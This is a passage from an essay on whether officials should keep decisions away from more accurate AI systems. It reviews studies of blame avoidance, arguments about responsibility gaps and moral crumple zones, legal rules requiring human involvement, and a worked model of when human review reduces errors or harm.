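In some other experiments, using AI reduced blame. *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025) reports a survey of 1,098 Chinese citizens, who assigned less blame for errors when AI had made or assisted the decision. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2022) describes experiments on apparently biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. Participants held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had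 contributed, by about as much as when a human adviser had, even though they expected the algorithms to be less accurate in these fields.

Public bodies seem to find it harder to escape blame by using an algorithm. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, an experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, respondents held public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a person. They assigned more responsibility when the organisation had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside developer had. A public body could therefore reduce the blame it faces by buying a system instead of building one, even if the bought system is no better.

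These studies differ in country, type of harm and whether they measured blame or responsibility, so it is hard to say why their results diverge. But they give little support to the idea that officials withhold decisions from AI because the public punishes errors in delegated decisions far more harshly than officials' own errors. Officials might still believe that it does, or they might worry about blame from someone other than the public.

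### Handing over unpleasant decisions

In *With great power, comes great responsibility* (2016), Mary Steffel and two colleagues studied when people delegate decisions. Participants in seven experiments could choose things such as meals, hotels and investments, or delegate the choice. The paper reports that they were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when it was for someone else as when it was for themselves.

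Northeastern University's *New research explores why people 'pass the buck'* describes an experiment that separated fear of blame from discomfort with responsibility. Participants had to book one of several unattractive hotels, either for themselves or for their boss. They delegated the choice more often when the boss would know who made the booking than when the boss would not, which suggests fear of blame. But they also delegated more often for a boss who would never know than for themselves, so some people apparently dislike being responsible for another person's bad outcome even when nobody can blame them.

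Participants delegated to people of equal or higher status who would be officially responsible for the outcome, the researchers explain in The Irish Times' *Research gives insight into why delegation occurs*. They avoided delegating to subordinates because they expected to be blamed for the outcome anyway. Steffel reports that when all the options were unappealing, people would delegate even to a colleague who knew nothing about the subject. They were no keener than usual to delay the decision or flip a coin, neither of which would have relieved them of responsibility.

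An AI system can't hold an office or lose a job, so officials may see little point in giving it their unpleasant decisions. *Hiding Behind Machines* reviews several experiments that fit this pattern, in which people resisted letting algorithms make decisions that affected others. But this doesn't fully explain why an official would withhold a decision from a more accurate system. If each error brings the same blame either way, the official would get less blame by using the system, because it makes fewer errors. An official who still withholds the decision must have another reason, such as distrusting the system or expecting extra blame for using it.

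In *Blame the Machine?*, Maasland and Weißmüller (2022) tested whether people would use an algorithm to avoid an unpleasant task. They asked 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany to imagine being a senior manager who had to predict the future performance of ten software engineers. About half learned that the best performers would get a promotion, and the others learned that the worst would lose their jobs. All participants could make the predictions themselves or leave them to an algorithm.

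If people delegate to avoid blame, they should have delegated dismissals more often than promotions. The rates were 25% for dismissals and 21% for promotions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Maasland and Weißmüller adjusted for people's confidence in the algorithm and other factors, the estimate changed direction but was still too uncertain to mean much. Watching the algorithm make practice predictions had a larger effect. Only 15% of those who had watched it delegated, compared with 30% of those who had not. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same reaction.

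Maasland and Weißmüller conclude that aversion to algorithms outweighs blame avoidance. However, their experiment is a weak test of blame avoidance, because nobody was really going to lose a job or complain, and the researchers didn't measure how much blame participants expected. Only 66 people delegated at all, so the researchers could also have missed a fairly large effect. Participants also gave up little accuracy by refusing the algorithm, since its predictions were off by an average of 20.0 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 20.7 for people's own.

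### Managers who could share responsibility

In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (2023) gave managers a forecasting task in which they could be blamed for errors. The 143 participants, all working managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, imagined running a business that sold walking aids. Each received a sales forecast from either a human marketing expert or an AI system and could adjust it. If the final forecast was off by more than 10%, the company's board would question the manager's competence and demand a written justification.

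Some managers would not have to justify anything if they left the adviser's forecast unchanged, however wrong it turned out to be. The researchers had deliberately made the forecast bad by using a method that doesn't suit sales with a rising trend, so these managers had to choose between improving the forecast and protecting themselves.

| Adviser | Could the manager shift the blame? | Average adjustment to the forecast | Average error of the final forecast |
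|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | No | 5.05% | 16.98% |
| Human expert | Yes | 2.76% | 18.40% |
| AI system | No | 5.18% | 16.96% |
| AI system | Yes | 5.99% | 16.97% |

Managers made smaller changes to the human expert's forecast when they could shift the blame, and their final forecasts were less accurate. They didn't make smaller changes to the AI system's forecast, although the rules offered the same protection. Aschauer and colleagues conclude that managers prefer to share responsibility with people. Managers who felt comfortable interacting with AI came closer to treating it like the human expert. When they could shift the blame, they changed its forecast by 4.5% on average, compared with 6.9% among those who felt less comfortable.

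This experiment comes closer than the others to showing why an official might prefer a human adviser to a machine, accuracy aside. It also shows how blame avoidance can make people follow bad advice. The AI system's forecast was poor, so the managers who changed it were right to do so and were not showing algorithm aversion.

The evidence is fragile, though. The researchers began with 225 managers and excluded those who misunderstood the instructions. That left 23 in the group that could blame a human expert and 33 to 44 in each of the others. If the instructions for the human-expert group were harder to follow, the managers who remained in it may have differed from those in the other groups. The difference between human and AI advisers also narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

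### Voters, superiors, courts and the press

"Blame" covers several threats. Voters can remove an elected judge, superiors can block a promotion, courts can award damages, and newspapers can turn one case into a scandal. The experiments measure only some of these.

Ozer and colleagues came closest to measuring blame from voters, and found that the algorithm had no effect on support for the judge. Tao and colleagues also surveyed citizens, but not about an election. Many officials who withhold decisions from AI, including military officers and intelligence analysts, are not elected.

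Superiors probably matter more to officials. In the German survey, managers gave twice as many examples of pressure from superiors as of politics, and an analyst's career depends on the people who read the analysis. Politicians can be hard superiors to please. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* reports research by Donald Moynihan and Poul Nielsen on how politicians use performance information. Moynihan and Nielsen argue that officials learn to avoid low scores rather than pursue high ones. Of the experiments on AI, only the one by Aschauer and colleagues includes the threat of a superior's displeasure, and the superior was an imaginary board. The worked example requires a figure for how much more severely real superiors treat an error made by an AI system than one made by an official, and nobody has yet measured it.

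None of these experiments measures the effect of the threat of legal action, which could make officials more likely to follow AI systems. Ozer and colleagues mention a school therapist who told *The New Yorker* that he would be unlikely to go against an AI system's assessment that a student might be suicidal, because of the potential liability. Overriding the system leaves a written record that the official ignored a warning, while following it leaves a record that is easier to defend if the system was approved for the purpose.

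The experiments also leave out the press. They average the responses of hundreds of people who each read a short story, whereas an official may fear a single case that dominates the news for a week. If an AI system's error is more likely than an official's to become national news, the official could have good reason to worry even if the average reader is forgiving about AI. A researcher could check this by comparing how often newspapers report similar errors by officials and by AI systems.

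Recent research on civil servants gives some reason to doubt that self-interest is their main motive. König and Weißmüller (2025), in *Why Do Civil Servants Delegate*, asked 300 German civil servants to choose between different ways of using AI to counsel members of the public. How well the AI would serve clients influenced their choices most, while efficiency and social norms had less influence. However, officials may give public-spirited answers in a survey, and bad counselling seldom makes the news, so they have less to fear from a single mistake than a judge deciding on bail does.

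## The view that a person must answer for the decision

Some defenders of withholding would leave a decision with an official even if the official had nothing to fear and the system was plainly more accurate. They argue for responsibility retention, the principle that certain decisions are legitimate only if a person weighs the reasons, can explain them afterwards and has to answer for the result. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) quotes a blunt version from an old IBM training manual: nobody can ever hold a computer accountable, so a computer must never make a management decision.

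Under responsibility retention, a named official makes the decision so that people know whom to question. An official who is avoiding blame may also keep the decision, so the two can look alike, but that official wants as few questions as possible. A judge who writes out the reasons for a long sentence makes it easier to appeal. If the judge writes only that the defendant "poses a risk", the judge has kept the power to decide but accepted little of the duty to answer for the decision.

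Following this principle can cause serious harm, because other people suffer from every extra mistake the official makes. Anyone who defends it has to explain what justifies that harm.

### The responsibility gap

One answer is that without a responsible person, some harms would have nobody to answer for them. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave this problem its name. Matthias, a programmer turned philosopher, argued in roughly five steps:

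1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has that control. The maker specifies what the machine will do, and the operator accepts responsibility by using it as specified. If a candle in normal use burns down a house, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is.
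3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Supervision often can't restore control, because the machine has better information than the operator or acts too fast.
5. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

Matthias concludes that machines will cause more and more harm for which it would be unjust to blame anyone. One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors to improve, so its maker can't remove them all and may have done nothing wrong.

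The third step applies only to some systems. Matthias accepts that people can inspect and correct a program built from explicit rules, so a bail tool that adds up points from a fixed list leaves no such gap. A neural network is harder to inspect and correct, because what it has learned is spread across many numerical weights and people can only infer it by testing the network's behaviour.

An obvious remedy is to have an expert check each output and take responsibility for it. Matthias dismisses this in a footnote about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, because the machine is meant for places that have no expert. Courts and intelligence agencies do have experts, so for them a responsibility gap arises if they remove the expert from the decision or if the expert cannot check the system's output.

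Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to war. Matthias wanted law and morality to adapt to learning machines, but Sparrow concluded that armies should not use fully autonomous weapons. Sparrow imagines an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should stand trial when an AI does it.

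The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. And the more it learns from experience, the less responsible they are for its choices, just as parents are not responsible for what their grown-up children do. The commander is a more natural candidate, since officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target. But this weapon picks its own targets, and Sparrow thinks that at some point it becomes unfair to blame the commander for its choices. The last candidate is the machine itself, but punishing it would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people took seriously, and an army with such machines would have to mourn them as it mourns soldiers.

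Sparrow's remaining premise is that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people without accepting responsibility means treating them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who made the decision and why. Using a weapon breaks this condition if nobody can fairly answer for what it does.

A lower error rate would not remove the objection. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height, but sending one would still be wrong, because the child is too independent for the commander to be in control and too young to answer for the killing.

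How strongly this argument counts against present systems depends on what "autonomous" means. Sparrow means machines that act on something like their own beliefs and goals. Sparrow leaves open whether any will exist, and accepts that the weapons of 2007 were morally similar to artillery. The premise about respect is also open to dispute. Sparrow later built a separate argument on it, and *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies that using widely accepted weapons shows the enemy no more respect than using autonomous ones. Sparrow had already conceded in the 2007 paper that using anti-personnel mines also fails to show the enemy respect, and treated this as part of what is wrong with mines.

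### Responsibility for choosing the system

Other philosophers think the gap closes if we look beyond the moment of the decision for the people responsible. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command solves Sparrow's problem, because the officials who approve a weapon, the engineers who test it and the commander who sends it into battle can each answer for their own part. In civilian government, an agency head can answer for buying a system, deciding which cases it handles, setting its warning threshold, and failing to switch it off when its results get worse.

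On this reply, Matthias's first step is right, but control can come from knowing how often a system errs. Nobody could have predicted that the lift would strand that executive on that day, but its maker could have measured how often such lifts strand people. Matthias rejects this because a statistic doesn't guarantee against an error. But we don't usually require a guarantee. A health ministry that approves a vaccine knows roughly how many people will react badly, though not which people, and it can answer for judging the risk worthwhile. An agency that lets a system with a 2% error rate decide 1,000 cases can expect about 20 mistakes and explain why it accepted them.

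Matthias's own views allow for this. In his 2004 paper, he says of the cancer machine that society has chosen a risky technology because it expects the benefits to be greater. According to The Irish Times (2023), he later thought that closing the gap meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple. That would make little sense if such companies could never fairly be held responsible for anything.

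Some philosophers go further and suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a weapon does. That would guarantee that someone answers for each death. But that person would be answering for choices they couldn't influence, which Sparrow thought unfair, although they would at least have agreed to it.

A defender of responsibility retention can accept most of this and still object to delegation. A prisoner denied parole wants to know why. The system's greater accuracy is a reason to use it instead of the parole board, but it doesn't explain why this prisoner was turned down. Where the state owes someone reasons about their own case, an agency head who answers for the system as a whole has not given those reasons. This objection applies most clearly to sentencing and parole. It applies less well to air defence, since intercepting a missile doesn't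 decide a person's case, though if an airliner were shot down by mistake, the passengers' relatives would certainly want an explanation.

### Whether people want a human to decide

Psychologists have tested whether the public shares the principle. In four studies from *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray asked people in the United States and Canada how acceptable it was for a machine or a human to make life-changing decisions. Each participant read about only one decision-maker. Ratings run from 1 to 5, with 5 the most acceptable.

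| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to grant parole (no outcome given) | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Whether to fire a missile at a terrorist (average of good and bad outcomes) | 3.53 | 1.90 |
| Whether to perform risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Whether to perform risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

People objected to the machine even when it made the same choice as the human and the choice turned out well. Bigman and Gray attribute this partly to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel. Giving the machine an expressive voice and having it describe its emotions barely made it more acceptable.

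Bigman and Gray tested whether people would accept lower accuracy to have a human decide. They asked 201 people to choose between a doctor and a computer for the surgery decision. When both had a success rate of 75%, only 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose the computer, but more than a quarter still chose the doctor.

However, the gain had to be obvious to affect people's ratings. In another version, each person rated only one decision-maker, after reading that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. Ratings did not clearly differ between decision-makers with a 75% success rate and those with a 95% rate. This may matter for public debate, because people often hear about a government system's record without hearing how often officials make the same mistakes.

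When people could also choose to have the doctor decide with the computer's advice, 64 out of 100 did, while 32 chose the doctor alone and four chose the computer alone. Many people therefore seem happy for a machine to influence a serious decision as long as a person makes it. But people have good reason to put accuracy first in surgery, since the patient and the doctor want the same thing. The parole study gave no success rates, so it can't show how much accuracy people would give up to have a human judge a prisoner.

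People may also value a human's freedom to make exceptions. In *People prefer moral discretion to algorithms*, Jauernig and colleagues used experiments with real incentives and found that people preferred humans who had discretion to algorithms that rigidly applied fairness principles written by humans. A second experiment suggested that people preferred the humans because they could set the rules aside, rather than because they wanted a person to be present.

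Grove and Meehl's comparisons of experts with formulas suggest that much human error comes from discretion, which is awkward for defenders of the principle that a person must answer for the decision. The discretion that lets a judge show mercy to one defendant also lets the judge treat another more harshly than the rules require.

Whether people think a decision is fair is a separate question from who they would like to make it. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) asked 4,250 people in Germany to rate the fairness of official decisions about a refugee's request to move nearer to his sister, a child's daycare place and a student's university application. Some read a letter signed by an official, while others read that the decision was fully automated. The letters also differed in how fully they explained the decision. Some only mentioned "applicable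 regulations", others set out the general rule, and the fullest explained how the rule applied to the applicant.

People rated human decisions as fairer than automated ones. On a seven-point scale, the difference was about 0.6 points when the letter gave no reasons, but only about 0.2 when it explained the individual case. An automated decision with an explanation of why the person was refused was estimated to score about 0.6 points higher than a human decision with no explanation.

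This suggests that people want a human decision partly for the explanation, which an official may fail to give and a machine could sometimes provide. But the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, whereas a real system that works from statistical patterns may produce a fluent reason that has little to do with how it reached its answer. The participants were also judging other people's applications, and nobody's liberty was at stake.

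Partly automated decisions fall between fully human and fully automated ones in perceived fairness. Henning and Langenbach cite earlier work by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach in which more human oversight made automated public decisions seem fairer. They also cite studies in which people preferred automation, including for traffic control and university admissions, so the public does not always object to it.

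Officials' own preferences are easy to mistake for principle. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured how much people value the right to make a decision, apart from any better result it brings them. A large majority of their participants valued it for its own sake. If judges and officers are like them, some will keep decisions because they like being in charge, even if they don't distrust the system, fear blame or feel any duty to the people affected. That preference gives a defendant no reason to accept more errors.

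### Rules that require a person

Governments have written versions of the principle into rules, which differ in how closely a person must be involved in each decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts that require such processing and for laws that authorise it. Under the consent and contract exceptions, those affected can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

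The article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an official who approves each recommendation could take the whole process outside it. The EU's Court of Justice limited this loophole in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The regulation does not cover criminal justice, for which the EU has a separate directive. In the United States, Wisconsin's Supreme Court set a similar limit in *State v. Loomis*, ruling that a risk score may not determine a sentence.

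Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers "high-risk" systems, including some that courts, police and migration authorities use. Companies must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. These requirements were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing and justice. The Act also lets people affected by certain decisions involving high-risk systems ask for a "meaningful" explanation of the system's role. It exempts military systems.

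The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires that these weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use, and the people who authorise or operate them must follow the law of war. The directive therefore places much of the responsibility on those who approve and deploy the weapon, as Schulzke would.

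Governments want a person to make the decision itself when it concerns the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over any such decision. Their statement is a political commitment, not a treaty, and it includes no way to check whether either side complies.

### When the responsible person has little control

A rule can make someone responsible for a decision without giving that person much power over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warns that human operators in this position end up taking the blame for failures they could barely influence, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it. The title compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

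One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor. The operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged filters that set off the accident. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without "human failures", though it also found problems throughout the system.

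In 2009 an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right response, but whenever a pilot did so, the warning started again. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish notes that US regulators treat an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, which means that if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be considered to have failed.

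Elish's most recent case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise her, and automatic braking was switched off. Yet within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver, who may have been watching a video, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Elish chose these accidents to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often it happens. The operators did make serious mistakes in some of them, and Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall. Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't have known anything was wrong, and by the time the story became public, investigators had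 spent months tracing the fault.

Even so, this is a serious objection to responsibility retention. The public can blame a person, as the Americans did when a judge followed an algorithm, but that person may not have had control. The Australian officer with ninety seconds to authorise a strike can sign the order and answer questions about it later, but has little chance to weigh the reasons for it. Sparrow also foresaw that an army could always name a responsible officer, but would risk treating that officer unjustly.

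The best reply is to make control a condition of responsibility, as Matthias does in the first step of his argument. Officials should answer for a decision only if they had the information, time and authority to decide otherwise. If they didn't, the people who designed, bought or staffed the system should answer for it. Elish suggests reconsidering certification, which currently tests the autopilot but not how well pilots and autopilot work together. A court could apply the same idea by making sure judges know what a risk score is based on, have time to hear the defendant and can depart from the score without penalty.

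Requiring a person to answer for a decision sometimes favours delegating it to a machine. If an air defence crew has only a few seconds before a missile arrives, nobody can weigh the reasons for and against firing, and making an operator press the button provides someone to blame but adds very little judgment. A commander who decides in advance when the battery may fire by itself has time to think, and can fairly answer for what it does.

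## The view that human review is a safety margin

Some defenders of withholding see human review as a safety margin, like the extra strength engineers build into a bridge in case their calculations are wrong or the steel is weaker than the samples they tested. They can accept that a system errs less often than officials do, and even that officials are often wrong when they overrule it. But they worry that the system could fail badly in a situation its tests didn't cover. An official who can still overrule it may then prevent the harm.

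### Why a good test record may not be enough

Testing is much better at ruling out common failures than rare ones. Suppose a system gets through 1,000 test cases without a serious failure. If its true failure rate were 3 in 1,000, the chance of this would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the testers can be fairly confident only that the rate is lower than that. At that rate, a system making 100,000 decisions a year would have about 300 serious failures. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the testers would need about three million cases without a serious failure.

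This calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble real ones. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a tool that the software company Epic had for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In old records the prescription revealed the diagnosis, but a doctor who still needs the warning hasn't prescribed anything yet. A larger test on the same kind of records would have produced the same misleading result.

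Conditions can change even after a fair test. Brookings (2020) argues that machines may be able to replace people where a problem is well defined and relevant data are plentiful, but that military problems are usually more ambiguous and reliable data sparser. In war, an opponent also looks for conditions in which a system fails. A 1% error rate is an average over the test cases. If an enemy finds a decoy that fools the software, it can use that decoy every time, and the software may then misidentify nearly everything.

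Ramos (2026) makes this case in *We Shot the Wrong People*, drawing on experience as a US Army Ranger in Afghanistan. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea, where there is little to confuse them. But a figure in a window on a city street could be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot, and the enemy wants soldiers to guess wrong. Ramos therefore wants a person to make every decision to kill in close combat.

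Ramos's own worst decision complicates this argument. In 2009 radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in, so he authorised his soldiers to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that software able to flag contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome. His mistake was not unusual. *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that military researchers traced about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. Deception and confusion are good reasons to want a second check on people's judgments as well as machines'.

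People have one advantage over shared software, which is that they seldom all make the same mistake at once. Suppose that 100 air defence batteries each meet the same unusual type of airliner. If each crew independently has a 4% chance of mistaking it for a missile, about four crews will do so. If all 100 batteries instead run the same software, with a 2% chance of a fault that makes it misread this aircraft, the expected number of errors falls to two, but there is a 2% chance that all 100 batteries will make the error. An air force can investigate four errors and warn the other crews, but it has no chance to do this if all 100 batteries make the error simultaneously.

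Real crews share training and doctrine, so their errors aren't fully independent, but copies of a program are far more alike. In its AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the US defence department now calls itself, aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models and to have the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. A fault in a widely used model could therefore spread through the department before anybody had much experience with the model.

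Some errors also can't be undone. A commander who wrongly holds back a strike may get another chance, but the deaths from a wrongly approved strike are permanent. Hesitation can be irreversible too, as when an air defence officer holds fire for too long on a real missile.

### When review reduces errors

These are reasons to want a margin, but a human reviewer provides one only by catching enough of the system's errors without spoiling too many of its correct outputs. For a yes-or-no decision, three numbers settle whether that happens:

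- m is the system's error rate.
- c is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer corrects.
- w is the share of the system's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects.

After review, the remaining mistakes are the system errors that the reviewer let through, m(1 − c), and the correct outputs that the reviewer rejected, (1 − m)w:

Combined error rate = m(1 − c) + (1 − m)w

Without review the error rate is m. The combined rate is lower than that only if

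mc > (1 − m)w

In other words, the reviewer has to correct more errors than he or she introduces.

| System's error rate (*m*) | Errors corrected (*c*) | Correct outputs rejected (*w*) | Combined error rate | Effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 3.95% | Fewer errors |
| 5% | 40% | 4% | 6.8% | More errors |
| 1% | 40% | 0.4% | 1.0% | Almost none |
| 1% | 40% | 4% | 4.56% | Far more errors |

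If a system with a 5% error rate decides 1,000 cases, it makes 50 mistakes, and the official reviewing them corrects 20. If the official also rejects 1% of the 950 correct outputs, that adds 9.5 mistakes, so review still reduces the total. Rejecting 4% adds 38, and the official and the system together make more mistakes than the system alone.

Review becomes harder to justify as systems improve. If the error rate falls to 1%, the system makes only ten mistakes in 1,000 cases, and the reviewer corrects four. To reduce total errors, the reviewer must wrongly reject fewer than about 0.4% of the correct outputs. With no change in skill, a reviewer who wrongly rejects 1% of them would reduce the errors of the 5% system but increase those of the 1% system.

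The condition also determines how well a reviewer must tell good outputs from bad. The ratio of c to w has to exceed (1 − m)/m, which is 19 for a system with a 5% error rate and 99 for one with a 1% error rate. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, participants corrected about 39% of the model's errors, nearly the same share as in the table. But they also rejected about 28% of its correct verdicts, so their ratio was only 1.4, and they needed a ratio above 3 because the model was wrong a quarter of the time.

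Both figures depend on the reviewer and the setting. If officials approve outputs without checking them, c and w are both zero and review changes nothing. Judges vary widely in how often they depart from risk scores, so reviewing the same tool's outputs may improve decisions in some courtrooms and worsen them in others.

### Counting harm instead of errors

Someone who wants a safety margin can object that this formula gives every mistake the same weight. Let H be the number of times more harmful a missed system error is than a wrongful override. Review then reduces total harm if

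H × mc > (1 − m)w

In the last row of the table, review raises the number of mistakes in 10,000 cases from 100 to 456, but if H is 50, it still reduces the total harm by about a third. Without review, the system's 100 errors do 100 × 50 = 5,000 units of harm. The reviewer corrects 40 of them, and the remaining 60 do 3,000 units. The reviewer also wrongly rejects 396 correct outputs, which adds one unit each and brings the total to 3,396.

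This reviewer overrides the system 436 times and is right only 40 times, or 9% of the time. The overrides still reduce total harm whenever a missed error is more than about ten times as harmful as a wrongful override, so a record of frequent, mostly mistaken overrides doesn't by itself show that officials should give up the decision. A study that only counted errors would nonetheless find strong evidence of algorithm aversion, and an auditor might recommend taking away the power to override.

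The result depends heavily on H, and it is easy to choose a value that makes any amount of caution look wise. It also assumes that the reviewer corrects 40% of the errors that matter most. Some reviewers may catch obvious, harmless slips but miss the rare disasters, in which case c should be close to zero in this calculation. The calculation also leaves out the staff and delay that review involves.

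A wrongful override can also be more harmful than a system error. Suppose it is 50 times as harmful, because it means ignoring a genuine warning of an attack. The reviewer in the first row of the table, who reduced the number of errors, would then prevent 20 units of harm in 1,000 cases and cause 475. It would therefore make sense to review only outputs that could do permanent damage. For example, an army might require an officer to approve each strike that a system proposes, but let the system cancel a strike by itself.

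### Stanislav Petrov and independent information

A reviewer who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones can only reject some of them at random. Then c equals w, and review reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than half the time. To do better, the reviewer needs information that isn't subject to the same faults as the system.

The best-known example dates from 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when satellite data appeared to show the United States launching a nuclear missile, followed by four more. Petrov decided it was a false alarm. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was that he expected a real attack to be a barrage big enough to cripple the Soviet Union. He also distrusted the satellite system, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual, although it could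 only have detected missiles some minutes after launch. He later told *The Washington Post* that he had "a funny feeling in my gut", according to the National Security Archive, a research institute.

Investigators eventually found that sunlight reflected off cloud tops had caused a satellite to report missile launches, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, and programmers rewrote the software to filter out such reflections. The reflections couldn't affect the ground radar or what Petrov knew about nuclear strategy.

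A hypothetical calculation shows how much that knowledge could matter. Suppose that, given only the alarm, a real attack and a false alarm were equally likely. Suppose also that only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with just five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show that few. Once five missiles appear, a false alarm is 50 times as likely as an attack, and the probability of an attack drops from 50% to about 2%. Someone who knew nothing about American strategy would have found five launches more alarming than one.

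Reporting an attack would have been the safer choice for Petrov himself. He told the BBC that if he had done so, "nobody would have said a word against it". Afterwards he received a reprimand over his paperwork instead of the reward his superiors had promised, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. He thought the faults in the warning system had embarrassed senior officers and scientists.

A single success can't show how often Petrov would have been right. An officer who expects every real attack to be massive would also dismiss a real attack with five missiles, and no one knows how Petrov would have responded to one. The story includes one corrected error, which isn't enough to estimate w in the formula. The story is also famous because it ended well. Before the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, its combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew misread or misreported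 the data, according to the US Navy's investigation.

Petrov may not have prevented a war. In a 2006 statement quoted by RFE/RL, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that several systems had to confirm an attack before either country would even consider using nuclear weapons. Russia had an obvious interest in saying so, but Russia Matters notes that historians also disagree about how close such false alarms came to disaster. If the Russian account is right, radar might have exposed the false alarm without Petrov's help. A second sensor can supply independent information just as a person can. The argument for a human reviewer is stronger when the useful information, such as how an enemy is likely to begin a war, is hard to put into a machine.

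The case also differs from the usual dispute about withholding decisions from AI because the satellite system was full of bugs and nobody had shown that it was more accurate than the officers who watched it.

### Child welfare workers and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally tested how reviewers respond to false scores, which would be unethical to do deliberately to people who protect children. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began to see a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the authorities would later remove a child from home or receive another report about the child. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the tool labelled the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. But database searches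 sometimes returned zeros instead of real information, so some families received the wrong score. Most wrong scores were close to the correct ones.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared hotline workers' decisions on 11,802 reports with the scores those reports should have received. Workers investigated 66% of the cases labeled "mandatory", but only 57% of those mislabeled as such. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the hotline workers' concern was justified.

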